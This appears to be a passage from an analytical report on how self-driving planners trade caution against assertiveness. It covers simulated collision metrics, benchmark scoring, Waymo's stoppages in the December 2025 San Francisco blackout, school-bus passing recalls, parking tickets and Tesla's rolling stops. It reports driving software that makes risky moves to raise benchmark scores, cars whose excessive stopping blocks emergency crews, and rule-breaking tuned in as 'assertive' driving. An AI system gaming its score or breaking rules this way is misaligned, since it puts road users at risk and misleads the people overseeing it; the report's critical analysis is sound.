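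That result depends on the other drivers making room. Replayed vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, and among them the hybrid caused nearly five times as many collisions as the rule-based planner. Most real drivers will brake for a car that pushes in, but some won't notice it. The self-play policy caused collisions in only 0.5 per cent of scenes when copies of itself controlled the traffic, and longer training didn't steadily close the gap between that rate and its rate in other traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues think GIGAFLOW's varied drivers largely solve this problem but require enormous amounts of training and create a new design task, choosing the range of weights.

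Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a reward-conditioned policy and compared three of its styles. The aggressive style had the most collisions and reached its goal most often. The cautious style did worse than the normal one on both measures, reaching its goal less often and having slightly more collisions. They attribute the extra collisions to hesitation in dense traffic.

The imitation planner caused collisions in 15.3 per cent of scenes when the surrounding cars drove cautiously, but in only 1.7 per cent when they drove aggressively. It may have learned to drive as if other cars would keep moving, as human drivers would, in situations where the cautious cars stopped. The result fits the worry that people will run into cars that yield unexpectedly, but a planner that crashes this often is a poor stand-in for a human driver.

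A conditioned policy's other styles can help correct its failures. *CounterPlay* returns to a moment before the failure, retries the scene with different reward weights and uses the results for further training. More cautious driving may solve some scenes and more assertive driving others, so this training need not make the policy more cautious or more assertive overall.

### Counting how fast the collisions are

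A bump in a queue and a crash at full speed add equally to a collision rate. Severity matters when comparing settings, because a cautious car could have more minor collisions and an assertive one fewer but faster ones. Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so hitting a stationary object at 15 m/s releases nine times as much energy as hitting it at 5 m/s.

Self-play researchers take speed into account in training. GIGAFLOW has an extra penalty for fast collisions, and the Tartu formula makes the penalty grow in proportion to speed. Here is how an invented pair of settings would compare under different measures, with C at 1:

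| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| **Collisions per million miles** | 4 at 5 m/s | 2 at 15 m/s |
| **Total Tartu penalty** | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 2 × 2.5 = 5 |
| **Total energy, where an impact at 1 m/s counts as 1** | 4 × 25 = 100 | 2 × 225 = 450 |

B has fewer collisions and a slightly lower training penalty, but its collisions release more than four times as much energy. Training with this penalty could therefore favor the setting that hurts more people.

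Distelzweig and colleagues also use a collision penalty that depends on speed, but the relative difference between styles shrinks as speed rises. The penalty is a fixed amount, 0.2 for the aggressive style and 3 for the cautious one, plus 0.1 per m/s. Near walking pace, the cautious driver's penalty is several times the aggressive driver's, while at 20 m/s the penalties are 5 and 2.2. The aggressive driver therefore has little incentive to avoid minor bumps but still has one to avoid serious crashes.

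Even so, the results usually include the number of collisions but not their speeds. Sisask and colleagues, for example, report how often their cars hit something but not how hard. Without the speeds, nobody can tell whether a more assertive style would cause more serious injuries or only more dents.

### What the benchmark score rewards

Developers often choose between policies by a single benchmark score, so the formula behind it can decide how assertive the winner is. Distelzweig and colleagues multiply three factors, each 0 or 1, by a measure of how smoothly and neatly the car drove:

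score = no collision caused × stayed on the road × reached the goal × driving quality

A car that waits safely until time runs out scores zero, the same as one that crashes, so a stuck car can raise its expected score even with a manoeuvre that has a 90 per cent chance of causing a collision. The self-play policy therefore scored 46.7 out of 100 in the demanding scenes with reacting traffic, compared with 24.0 for the rule-based planner, even though it caused more collisions.

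Other benchmarks reward different behaviour. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan, which uses recorded traffic, has no penalty for running red lights, but it penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so running a red light can raise the score.

The study of training order by Ye and colleagues shows how a score can push a policy towards assertiveness. In the progress phase, they simply used the benchmark's combined score as the reward. Progress makes up five-twelfths of its weighted part and is the easiest component to improve, so the policy learned to press forward first. In the safety phase, they rewarded it for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and finishing near where the human driver did. They compared different orders on the same planner:

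| Training | Collision avoidance | Progress | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Progress only** | 94.8 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| **Safety only** | 99.1 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| **Both at once** | 98.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| **Safety, then progress** | 98.9 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| **Progress, then safety** | 98.6 | 88.9 | 91.8 |

The order of training matters. Training a policy for progress and then for safety led to better collision avoidance and more progress than training for both at once. Ye and colleagues explain that a policy trained for safety first explores only cautious driving and never finds better ways to make progress. When safety training comes second, it starts from assertive driving and removes much of the danger.

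But training for safety alone still gave the best collision avoidance. It fell 0.9 points short of a perfect score, while the winning order fell 1.4 points short. The winning order had the higher combined score because its progress score was 7.4 points higher. At the scores in the table, one more collision in every 100 scenes lowers the combined score by about 0.9 points, and each extra point of progress raises it by about 0.4. A little over 2 points of progress therefore offset one extra collision per 100 scenes, a trade that regulators would not accept on public roads.

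Ye and colleagues also tried adding time to collision, a measure of how close the car comes to a crash, to the safety reward. The collision avoidance score rose from 98.6 to 98.7, but progress fell from 88.9 to 86.9 and the combined score from 91.8 to 91.2. They judged the policy over-conservative and left the measure out. The rejected version still made about as much progress as human drivers, who score 87.5 for progress on this benchmark.

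Reporting safety and progress separately lets readers see the trade-off between them. On the Waymax simulator, the planner of Zhang and colleagues collided in 2.77 per cent of scenes and made 93.7 per cent of the expected progress, while another planner collided in 3.17 per cent and made 99.6 per cent. Choosing between them requires deciding whether the extra progress justifies the extra collisions.

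### Why simulated collisions don't give injury rates

The raw collision rates are far too high to describe real driving, so multiplying them by the miles a fleet drives would not give a meaningful estimate of its collisions. In 1,000 ordinary scenes with reacting traffic, the self-play policy tested by Distelzweig and colleagues caused a collision in 1.4 per cent. Each scene lasts about nine seconds, which works out to 14 collisions in two and a half hours, or one every 11 minutes.

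Flaws in the simulator cause some simulated collisions. The GIGAFLOW policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five. In many of the others, a simulated driver swerved into the car or the scene began with the vehicles already touching.

Other simplifications make driving look too safe. The Tartu policies are given the exact position of every nearby vehicle, whereas a real car relies on noisy sensors and may not detect a child behind a van. To address part of this problem, Rowe and colleagues trained a policy on simple rendered boxes and then adapted it to camera images. In a photorealistic simulator, it completed only 50.1 per cent of its routes on average, still slightly better than the planners trained on human driving.

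The way benchmarks assign fault also hides a typical risk of cautious driving. Distelzweig and colleagues don't count a collision against the self-driving car if another vehicle hits it from behind, unless the self-driving car was changing lanes. A planner whose car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind would therefore keep a clean collision record, although NHTSA found that Zoox cars had contributed to crashes by braking this way.

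These simulators don't model injuries. GIGAFLOW detects when two vehicles touch but doesn't simulate the impact, so its results don't show whether anyone inside would be hurt. To estimate injuries, researchers would need the speed and angle of each collision, the kinds of road users involved, and evidence of how often similar crashes injure people. They would also have to match the simulated scenes to the mix of situations a fleet encounters on real streets.

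## Stopping when unsure, and the roads it blocks

In a simulator, a scene with a stuck car ends, but a car stuck on a real street may block a bus or a fire engine, even though it is unlikely to hit anyone while it waits.

### From doubt to retrieval

A driverless car that is unsure how to proceed can go through up to five steps, and the company chooses how cautious to be at each one:

1. The software's confidence in what it detects, or in its plan, falls below a threshold. The higher the threshold, the more often the car stops.
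2. The car sends a request to remote assistance, staff who advise it from a distance. The company decides which situations need their confirmation and how many of them are on duty.
3. The car waits for an answer. Engineers decide how long it holds its position and whether it moves aside in the meantime.
4. If it still can't continue, it seeks a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. Engineers decide how far it may drive to find a better place than the traffic lane.
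5. Staff come to drive or tow it away. The company decides how many crews to keep nearby and when to send them.

When a car stops because it is unsure what to do, remote assistance usually resolves the problem. Waymo says its agents answer specific requests from the car with advice that the software can use or reject. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). One agent for every 43 cars is enough only if few cars need help at once. Most agents also can't move a stopped car themselves. Waymo said that only its US-based Event Response Team could do so, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

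*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has set its threshold for intervention high or low. The report focuses more on signal delays, which average between 100 and 300 milliseconds each way. These delays matter when someone steers a moving car remotely, as Tesla's staff may do at up to 10 mph, but make little difference to a stationary car waiting several minutes for an agent.

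Agents also make mistakes. Wrong advice from one led a Waymo to pass a stopped school bus. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Goes Rogue, Blocking Traffic & Evading Capture* describes an older case in Chandler, Arizona, where wrong advice left a car needing roadside staff to finish the trip.

Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often respond to a lost connection by trying to reach a minimal risk condition, typically a stop at the side of the road. But the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses companies that carry passengers in the state, notes in its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that these stops sometimes happen in an active traffic lane. Waymo tells riders that if the car can't continue, roadside staff will arrive within a few minutes and take over.

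### Why a safe stop can endanger a street

Stopping makes sense for a single car because a stationary car can't run into anybody. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, point out that this reasoning assumes everyone else can adapt to the stationary car. They can on a wide, quiet road, but on a narrow street drivers may have to swerve into the oncoming lane, and an ambulance may not get past. The stopped car may have no collision on its record even if somebody is hurt as a result.

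The risk grows when many cars stop together. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so an event that makes one stop may make hundreds stop, and they all depend on the same remote staff. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 12. If a blackout adds another 12 a minute, the backlog grows by four requests a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait another six minutes. If the blackout added only six requests a minute, no lasting backlog would form. A modest change in the threshold can therefore determine whether cars wait for seconds or minutes.

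The best threshold also depends on how long the car waits for an answer. Suppose a company treats wrongly deciding to go as being as bad as blocking the road for 100,000 seconds, and its agents are always right. If an answer takes ten seconds on a quiet day, the car should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.01 per cent. If a backlog lengthens the wait to ten minutes, the car should ask only when the chance is above 0.6 per cent. But a company would struggle to defend taking 60 times the risk because its staff were busy, so it has good reason to shorten the wait or give the car better information.

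### The San Francisco outage of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing with the Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns to go. Sometimes the software also requests confirmation from remote assistance that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". These checks had worked in smaller outages.

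At first they worked in this one too. Some signals were dark by noon, but Waymo noticed no significant problems in the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. it began calling cars back to their depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked faster to park the cars or bring them back. Service resumed the next day, except in limited areas that still had no power.

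During those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the Commission's definition of a stoppage. In over 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the other cars, including some that had parked out of the way of traffic. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a Waymo spokesperson said roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders made two.

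Reports of the outage often exaggerated the number of stalled cars. The filing lists more than 1,500 stops, an average of nearly two for each of the 829 cars in the area, but KQED and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

Waymo also cautioned that not all the stops happened at dark signals. Some may have been due to congestion, erratic driving by others, or routine situations such as a crowded merge. The cars coped with most of the dark signals. They crossed more than 7,000 that day, so even if every stop had happened at one, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. But Waymo hasn't said how long its cars blocked traffic in total, so a typical stop could have lasted three minutes or thirty. Its representatives declined to give city supervisors the total at a hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA.

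Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The cars did work as Waymo had designed them to, but the design was also part of the problem, because the checks dated from when the fleet was much smaller.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo staff now get an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, so they can react sooner. Waymo can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

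Context helps a car judge whether a signal that looks dark really is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one signal in 10,000 is normally dark, and that the software mistakes one working signal in 1,000 for a dark one, perhaps because of glare. Only about 9 per cent of the signals that look dark then really are, so it makes sense to check, because a car that treated the others as four-way stops might run a red light. In a blackout where nine signals in ten are dark, about 99.99 per cent of the signals that look dark really are, and checking is nearly pointless.

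Waymo says the cars can now cross such intersections "more decisively". This makes them more assertive, but on the invented numbers it would add little risk because the software has better grounds for its decision. Lowering the threshold everywhere would also have reduced requests, but it would have caused more mistakes on ordinary days.

The fix deals with dark signals, but another event that confuses many cars at once, such as an earthquake, could still overwhelm the remote staff. At the hearing, Waymo said it had improved staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added. It also wouldn't commit to connecting its software to the city's notices about areas to avoid, KQED reported.

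### What the stoppage metric counts

The Commission's metric provides a way to measure obstruction. For a detailed report, a stoppage event is a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without help from remote staff or someone at the scene. Time at a red light or a passenger pick-up doesn't count by itself, but if a car stops at a red light and then gets stuck, the time is counted from when it first stopped.

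Companies must record where each such stop happened and whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a bus or tram, a crosswalk, a fire station or a crew using lights and sirens. Stops of 30 seconds or more go into monthly fleet totals and averages. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only the stops that ended in manual retrieval, which would have reduced the count for the December outage from 1,593 to about 64.

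Even with this metric, a car gets no detailed report if it blocks an ambulance for 90 seconds, or if it stands still for five minutes and then continues without help. As a result, much of the hesitation in ordinary traffic goes unrecorded. Long and short stops also count the same. The two Waymos that kept a woman waiting for 50 minutes would add at most two to the count, the same as two cars that each got stuck for two minutes on an empty street. Since the metric measures the car's delay, it doesn't show how many people were stuck behind the car.

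The count can also be too high. Waymo argues that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed the help it received. In some of the 1,593 cases, the car may have been about to move anyway.

A bigger problem is that the public rarely sees the figures. In January 2026, Waymo refused to give the Commission the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it published the count for the outage, but it kept claiming confidentiality for its regular quarterly reports. Without figures for an ordinary Saturday, nobody outside the company can say how many of the 1,593 stops the blackout caused.

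### Interference with fire crews, police and transit

During the outage, at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. An ambulance was 40 minutes late, and firefighters were blocked on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's emergency management director says city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

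*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes video of city buses, as well as fire trucks, stuck behind Waymos. SFCTA's account of the hearing gives no number of delayed buses or passengers. The City and County of San Francisco conceded in a filing that its records could not fully show how the cars affected emergency response, so the count of three is a minimum.

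Waymo cars have also blocked emergency crews on days without a blackout. On 1 March 2026, one blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. In Dallas, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of crews responding to a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*).

In July 2026, the San Francisco Fire Department said it had 31 internal reports of incidents with driverless cars, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). In some of them, a Waymo responded to a fire engine's siren by stopping nose to nose with the engine. Stopping was cautious but wrong, because the car should have moved out of the engine's way. Firefighters can report a blockage by scanning a code on the car, but the department says this works only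 some of the time.

In 2023, when Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, also operated in the city, the fire department had logged about 50 written reports by August, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Comparing 50 with 31 doesn't show that things have improved, because the two counts may cover different periods and kinds of incident, and neither accounts for how much the cars drove. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 public comments sent to the Commission between 2020 and 2023, including residents' complaints about sudden stops and blocked emergency vehicles. People who write to a regulator are not a random sample, so the comments are weak evidence of how often this happened.

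Excessive caution explains only part of the interference. Two of the five types of incident on the city's 2023 list involved stopping. The other three involved driving, such as entering an emergency scene or nearly hitting a firefighter. In a letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" that included cars driving into active scenes and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. A more assertive setting might free a car blocking a fire station, but it could make these failures worse. NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. In a later speech, NHTSA's administrator said that several developers had presented plans and that the response had included a recall. Rules on response times and keeping cars out of emergency zones belong with the other legal requirements.

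### Whether the delays have hurt anyone

None of these accounts shows that a patient died or suffered a worse injury because a driverless car caused a delay. SFCTA doesn't say what was wrong with the patient waiting for the late ambulance, or what happened afterwards. Three people died in the Austin shooting and 14 went to hospital, but Tandon and colleagues give no evidence that the blocked ambulance changed the outcome for any of them. NHTSA warns in its letter that every second matters, but doesn't name anyone who was harmed.

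This is weak reassurance, because a death caused by delay is hard to identify. A forty-minute delay could kill someone in cardiac arrest but make no difference to someone with a broken wrist. To measure the harm, researchers would have to link the cars' stoppage records to ambulance and hospital records, and compare the delayed patients with similar ones whom crews reached on time. Such a study would need many cases, and few delays are known. The evidence so far supports the claim that stopped cars delay emergency crews and create a risk, but it isn't enough to estimate how many injuries result and compare them with the crashes that stopping prevents.

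### The case against stopping by default

Tandon and colleagues argue that driverless cars rely too much on stopping. They accept that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash and should remain an option, but they want cars to cooperate with the people around them when something unusual happens. For instance, a police officer at a closed road can wave a human driver through. A driverless car that can't interpret the gesture may stop and wait for remote staff while the officer tries to reach the company.

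To support this, they compiled a table of 11 entries from news reports, hearings and city documents, and traced each to a weakness in perception, planning or control. Several fit the argument well. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2024, cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. It may have been right for the Austin cars to stop, but not where they did.

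But at least four of the 11 entries describe cars that moved when they should have stayed still. One drove into downed wires, and another drove away from police officers during a stop. A third moved off briefly after an officer had pulled it over for driving without headlights. A fourth dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit first. Another entry concerns a delivery robot. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that no central system exists for reporting such incidents, so the table can't show how often stopping does more harm than good.

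They review several ways to make stopping less necessary:

| Proposal | What it could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise gestures | Let an officer direct the car | Smoke, bad weather and people with no authority to direct traffic |
| Understand spoken instructions | Let a firefighter tell the car to pull over | Unclear or conflicting commands |
| Share data on road works and closures | Warn the car before it gets there | Many places don't publish the data |
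| Allow staff to drive remotely | Clear a blocked lane without sending a crew | Network delays and lost connections |

One gesture-recognition system identified traffic controllers' signals correctly almost 97 per cent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but it was tested under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. At a real emergency scene, an error rate of 3 per cent could send a car towards a firefighter. Tandon and colleagues therefore want the software to estimate both how sure it is of the gesture and whether the person has the authority to give it. If engineers set the confidence threshold high, the car will sometimes ignore an officer and stay in the way, but if they set it low, a prankster in a yellow vest may be able to direct the car.

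## The move to assertive driving, and the record of broken rules

Waymo has also tackled the obstruction of traffic by making its cars less passive. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reported for the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that the change was "really necessary" for expanding the service in San Francisco's busy streets.

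At about the same time, Waymo's cars made an illegal U-turn in front of police, passed stopped school buses and received thousands of parking tickets. Most of these violations either have a known cause other than the more assertive driving style or have no established cause.

### What Waymo confirms and what people have seen

Waymo's cars used to give way even when they didn't have to. If one reached a four-way stop at the same moment as another driver, it would always let the other go first, Bindley said in a radio interview, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* The accounts of what changed come from very different sources:

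| Behaviour | Who describes it | Waymo's position |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck | Ludwick | Confirms that the cars now do this |
| Rolling through a stop sign | A resident, repeating a friend's story | Says it designs the cars to stop fully |
| Making an illegal U-turn | A police sergeant who saw it | No comment on specific incidents |
| Changing lanes without signalling | Bindley, without naming a witness | No comment on specific incidents |
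| Two cars changing lanes in a zigzag through a tunnel | A driver behind them | No comment on specific incidents |
| Accelerating as soon as a pedestrian had cleared the front of the car | The pedestrian | No comment on specific incidents |

Crossing a double yellow line is the only clear case of Waymo deliberately letting its cars break a rule. Ludwick defended it by pointing out that rules can conflict. Bindley said in the interview that Waymo denied intentionally programming its cars to bend rules. The two statements are compatible if Waymo regards crossing the line as the best way to resolve a conflict between rules. A more assertive planner could also break rules more often without anyone intending it, for instance by starting a manoeuvre before it has identified every sign.

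The story about the rolling stop is weak evidence because Bindley got it secondhand. Waymo's reply doesn't settle the matter either, since a car may not always do what its designers intended. Waymo could settle it by publishing the speeds of its cars at stop lines.

Some of the other behaviour may have been legal. Drivers can usually change lanes and move off once a pedestrian is out of the way, although the pedestrian in this case was startled. One regular rider welcomed the new style. She had avoided taking Waymos downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but now found they coped as well as an Uber driver. She also said they sometimes passed other cars very closely.

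The U-turn is much better documented. One night in September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for impaired drivers and talking about how human Waymos had become when a Waymo opposite them made a U-turn at an intersection with a no-U-turn sign. They pulled it over, and a remote operator apologised through the car's speaker and promised to look into it. California police could not cite a driverless car at the time, so a count of citations would have missed this violation.

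The officers' account doesn't explain why the car turned. The car's cameras may have missed the sign, its stored map may have lacked the restriction, or its planner may have had the rule but given it too little weight. Only the last would be a fault in the car's tuning.

### Passing stopped school buses

US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be about to cross the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and down its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened a federal investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

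By late November, the school district in Austin had documented 19 similar incidents and asked Waymo not to operate while buses were loading and unloading students. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall in December but declined to suspend its service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). In one of the Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Atlanta's public schools recorded six cases.

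Waymo's explanation to the regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), shows how the cars came to do this:

1. The car slowed down or stopped for the school bus, as it should.
2. The software predicted what the vehicles around it would do, and sometimes concluded that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. A feature that keeps Waymos from holding up such vehicles then made the car move off.
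4. The car passed the bus while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The feature already existed, but the problem appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The new predictions led the cars to conclude wrongly that they were in the way, and a feature intended to prevent obstruction then made them break a rule that protects children. The change to prediction was enough to cause this, even without making the cars more assertive.

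Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall. The new software no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus.

The violations continued, and at least one had a different cause, a remote agent's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students in Austin. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past. These preliminary findings are from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Until the agent answered, the software was more cautious than the drivers around it, since five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

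The NTSB later added an incident on 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymos to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025.

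This shows that the update didn't end the violations, but it doesn't show that the update had no effect. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the update and the query, so most incidents could have come after the update even if it had halved the weekly number. Judging the effect requires comparing rates before and after the update, but the public can't do so because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but a car can illegally pass a school bus without getting a citation.

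Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and NHTSA put the fleet's mileage at about two million miles a week. These figures give only a crude rate of roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles were driven nowhere near a school bus, so the rate is a poor measure of how the cars behave around one.

### Parking tickets

Parking tickets are by far the largest group of recorded violations. Gazetteer SF obtained the figures from the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency for *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Waymo received 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to mid-July. Fines for the 8,309 tickets from 2025 and 2026 came to $957,008.

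The weekly average of tickets rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 145 in 2026, but the fleet also grew. Gazetteer SF cites more than 800 cars in the Bay Area in August 2025, and Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, puts the number at more than 1,200 a year later. On those figures, each car got a ticket about every ten weeks in 2025 and every eight weeks in 2026. The difference is too small to mean much, because the fleet figures are rough and include cars outside the city.

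About a quarter of the tickets were for stopping in spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. Other common offences were stopping in prohibited spaces, double parking, obstructing traffic and blocking bike lanes. Many of these violations therefore also obstructed other road users.

The locations of the tickets suggest that the main cause is where Waymo lets its cars stop and wait. One address near Fisherman's Wharf accounted for 577 tickets, about seven a week, and an address two blocks away accounted for 369. More assertive driving doesn't readily explain repeated illegal parking at the same addresses. Waymo could probably avoid many of these tickets by moving its stopping points, though some passengers would have to walk further.

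Herger, who writes an enthusiast's blog about self-driving cars, blames the city instead. A robotaxi has to stop near its passengers, and San Francisco has nearly 500,000 registered vehicles competing for very little kerb space. Legal spots are hard to find as a result, but a blocked bike lane is still a hazard to cyclists. Waymo is also in a city programme for fleets that bills its tickets on a single invoice but doesn't let it contest them. The total may include tickets that another driver could have had cancelled.

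Waymo received 83 parking tickets worth $9,325 in Austin between the start of its service there and mid-July 2026. The Wall Street Journal obtained these figures from the city, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo’s 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*. Tow-away zones accounted for 64 tickets, unpaid meters for 13 and double parking for nine. These add up to more than 83, perhaps because some tickets list more than one offence. In a far more dangerous incident, police had a Waymo towed in January 2025 after it stopped partly across an active railway crossing.

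San Francisco has issued about a hundred times as many tickets as Austin. A difference in driving style is unlikely to explain the gap. Fleet size, the shortage of parking and the number of parking officers all affect the count, and Waymo's fleet figures for the two cities are not detailed enough to separate their effects.

### How much assertive tuning explains

Some of these cases have a documented cause, while for others outsiders can only guess:

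| Case | Likely cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a double yellow line | Deliberate setting | Waymo's own statement |
| School buses, September to November 2025 | Changed predictions, and a feature against obstruction that took priority over stopping | Waymo's recall report |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Wrong answer from remote assistance | NTSB's preliminary findings |
| Other school-bus cases after the update | Unknown | NHTSA is investigating |
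| San Bruno U-turn | Missed sign, error in the map or deliberate setting | No published explanation |
| Parking tickets | Mostly a service choice about where to stop | Types and locations of the tickets |
| Rolling stops | Unknown, if they happened | Second-hand account |

The school-bus fault comes closest to being an unintended effect of tuning the cars not to obstruct traffic. But in its recall report, Waymo attributes the fault to a particular feature and release, and doesn't mention the wider effort to make the cars assertive. The feature and that effort may have been separate projects.

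Outsiders can't easily show that assertive tuning caused any other violation. Waymo updates its software regularly and hasn't given a date for the change in style, so nobody outside the company can compare the cars' behaviour before and after it. The fleet grew over the same period, which would have increased the number of violations even if each car had driven as before. People who had heard that Waymos were becoming pushy may also have paid more attention to a quick start or a tight lane change.

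The biggest obstacle is that different faults can produce the same movement, as with the San Bruno U-turn. Telling them apart requires the car's internal records. NHTSA requested such records in the school-bus investigation, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions about other road users, and for an explanation of each decision. It also asked for extra views of the software's workings wherever this material would not fully explain what the car did.

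If an older, more deferential version of the software did not turn in a replay of the San Bruno scene, engineers would still have to check whether the difference came from the planner or from another part of the update, as it did with the school buses.

### Tesla, where the owner chooses

Tesla's rolling stops were a much clearer case of deliberate rule-breaking. From October 2020, a test version of Full Self-Driving let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The software did this only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The Assertive driving profile came with a warning to owners that the car might perform rolling stops.

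After meeting NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and removed the rolling-stop feature through a software update. It said it knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the feature. Tesla had written down the conditions under which the car would make a rolling stop, so the behavior was clearly deliberate and not a perception failure. Those conditions limited the danger, but the feature saved only a few seconds. Waymo's crossing of the double yellow line is easier to defend, since waiting behind the truck would hold up traffic.

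Tesla later introduced the five speed profiles that owners can now choose from, Sloth to Mad Max. It added Mad Max in October 2025, shortly after NHTSA had opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving. The investigation covers about 2.9 million cars and began with 58 incidents, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In six reports, a Tesla ran a red light at an intersection and then collided with other vehicles, according to Carrier Management (2025). In other incidents, cars drove on the wrong side of the road. All 58 incidents happened before Mad Max was introduced, so that profile cannot have caused them, although owners could already choose milder driving styles.

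The figures don't give a violation rate. The 2.9 million cars are those that have had the software, whether or not their owners use it, and 44 of the 58 incidents came from complaints to NHTSA. Most people who see their car miss a sign probably don't file a complaint, and a driver who brakes in time may prevent a violation.

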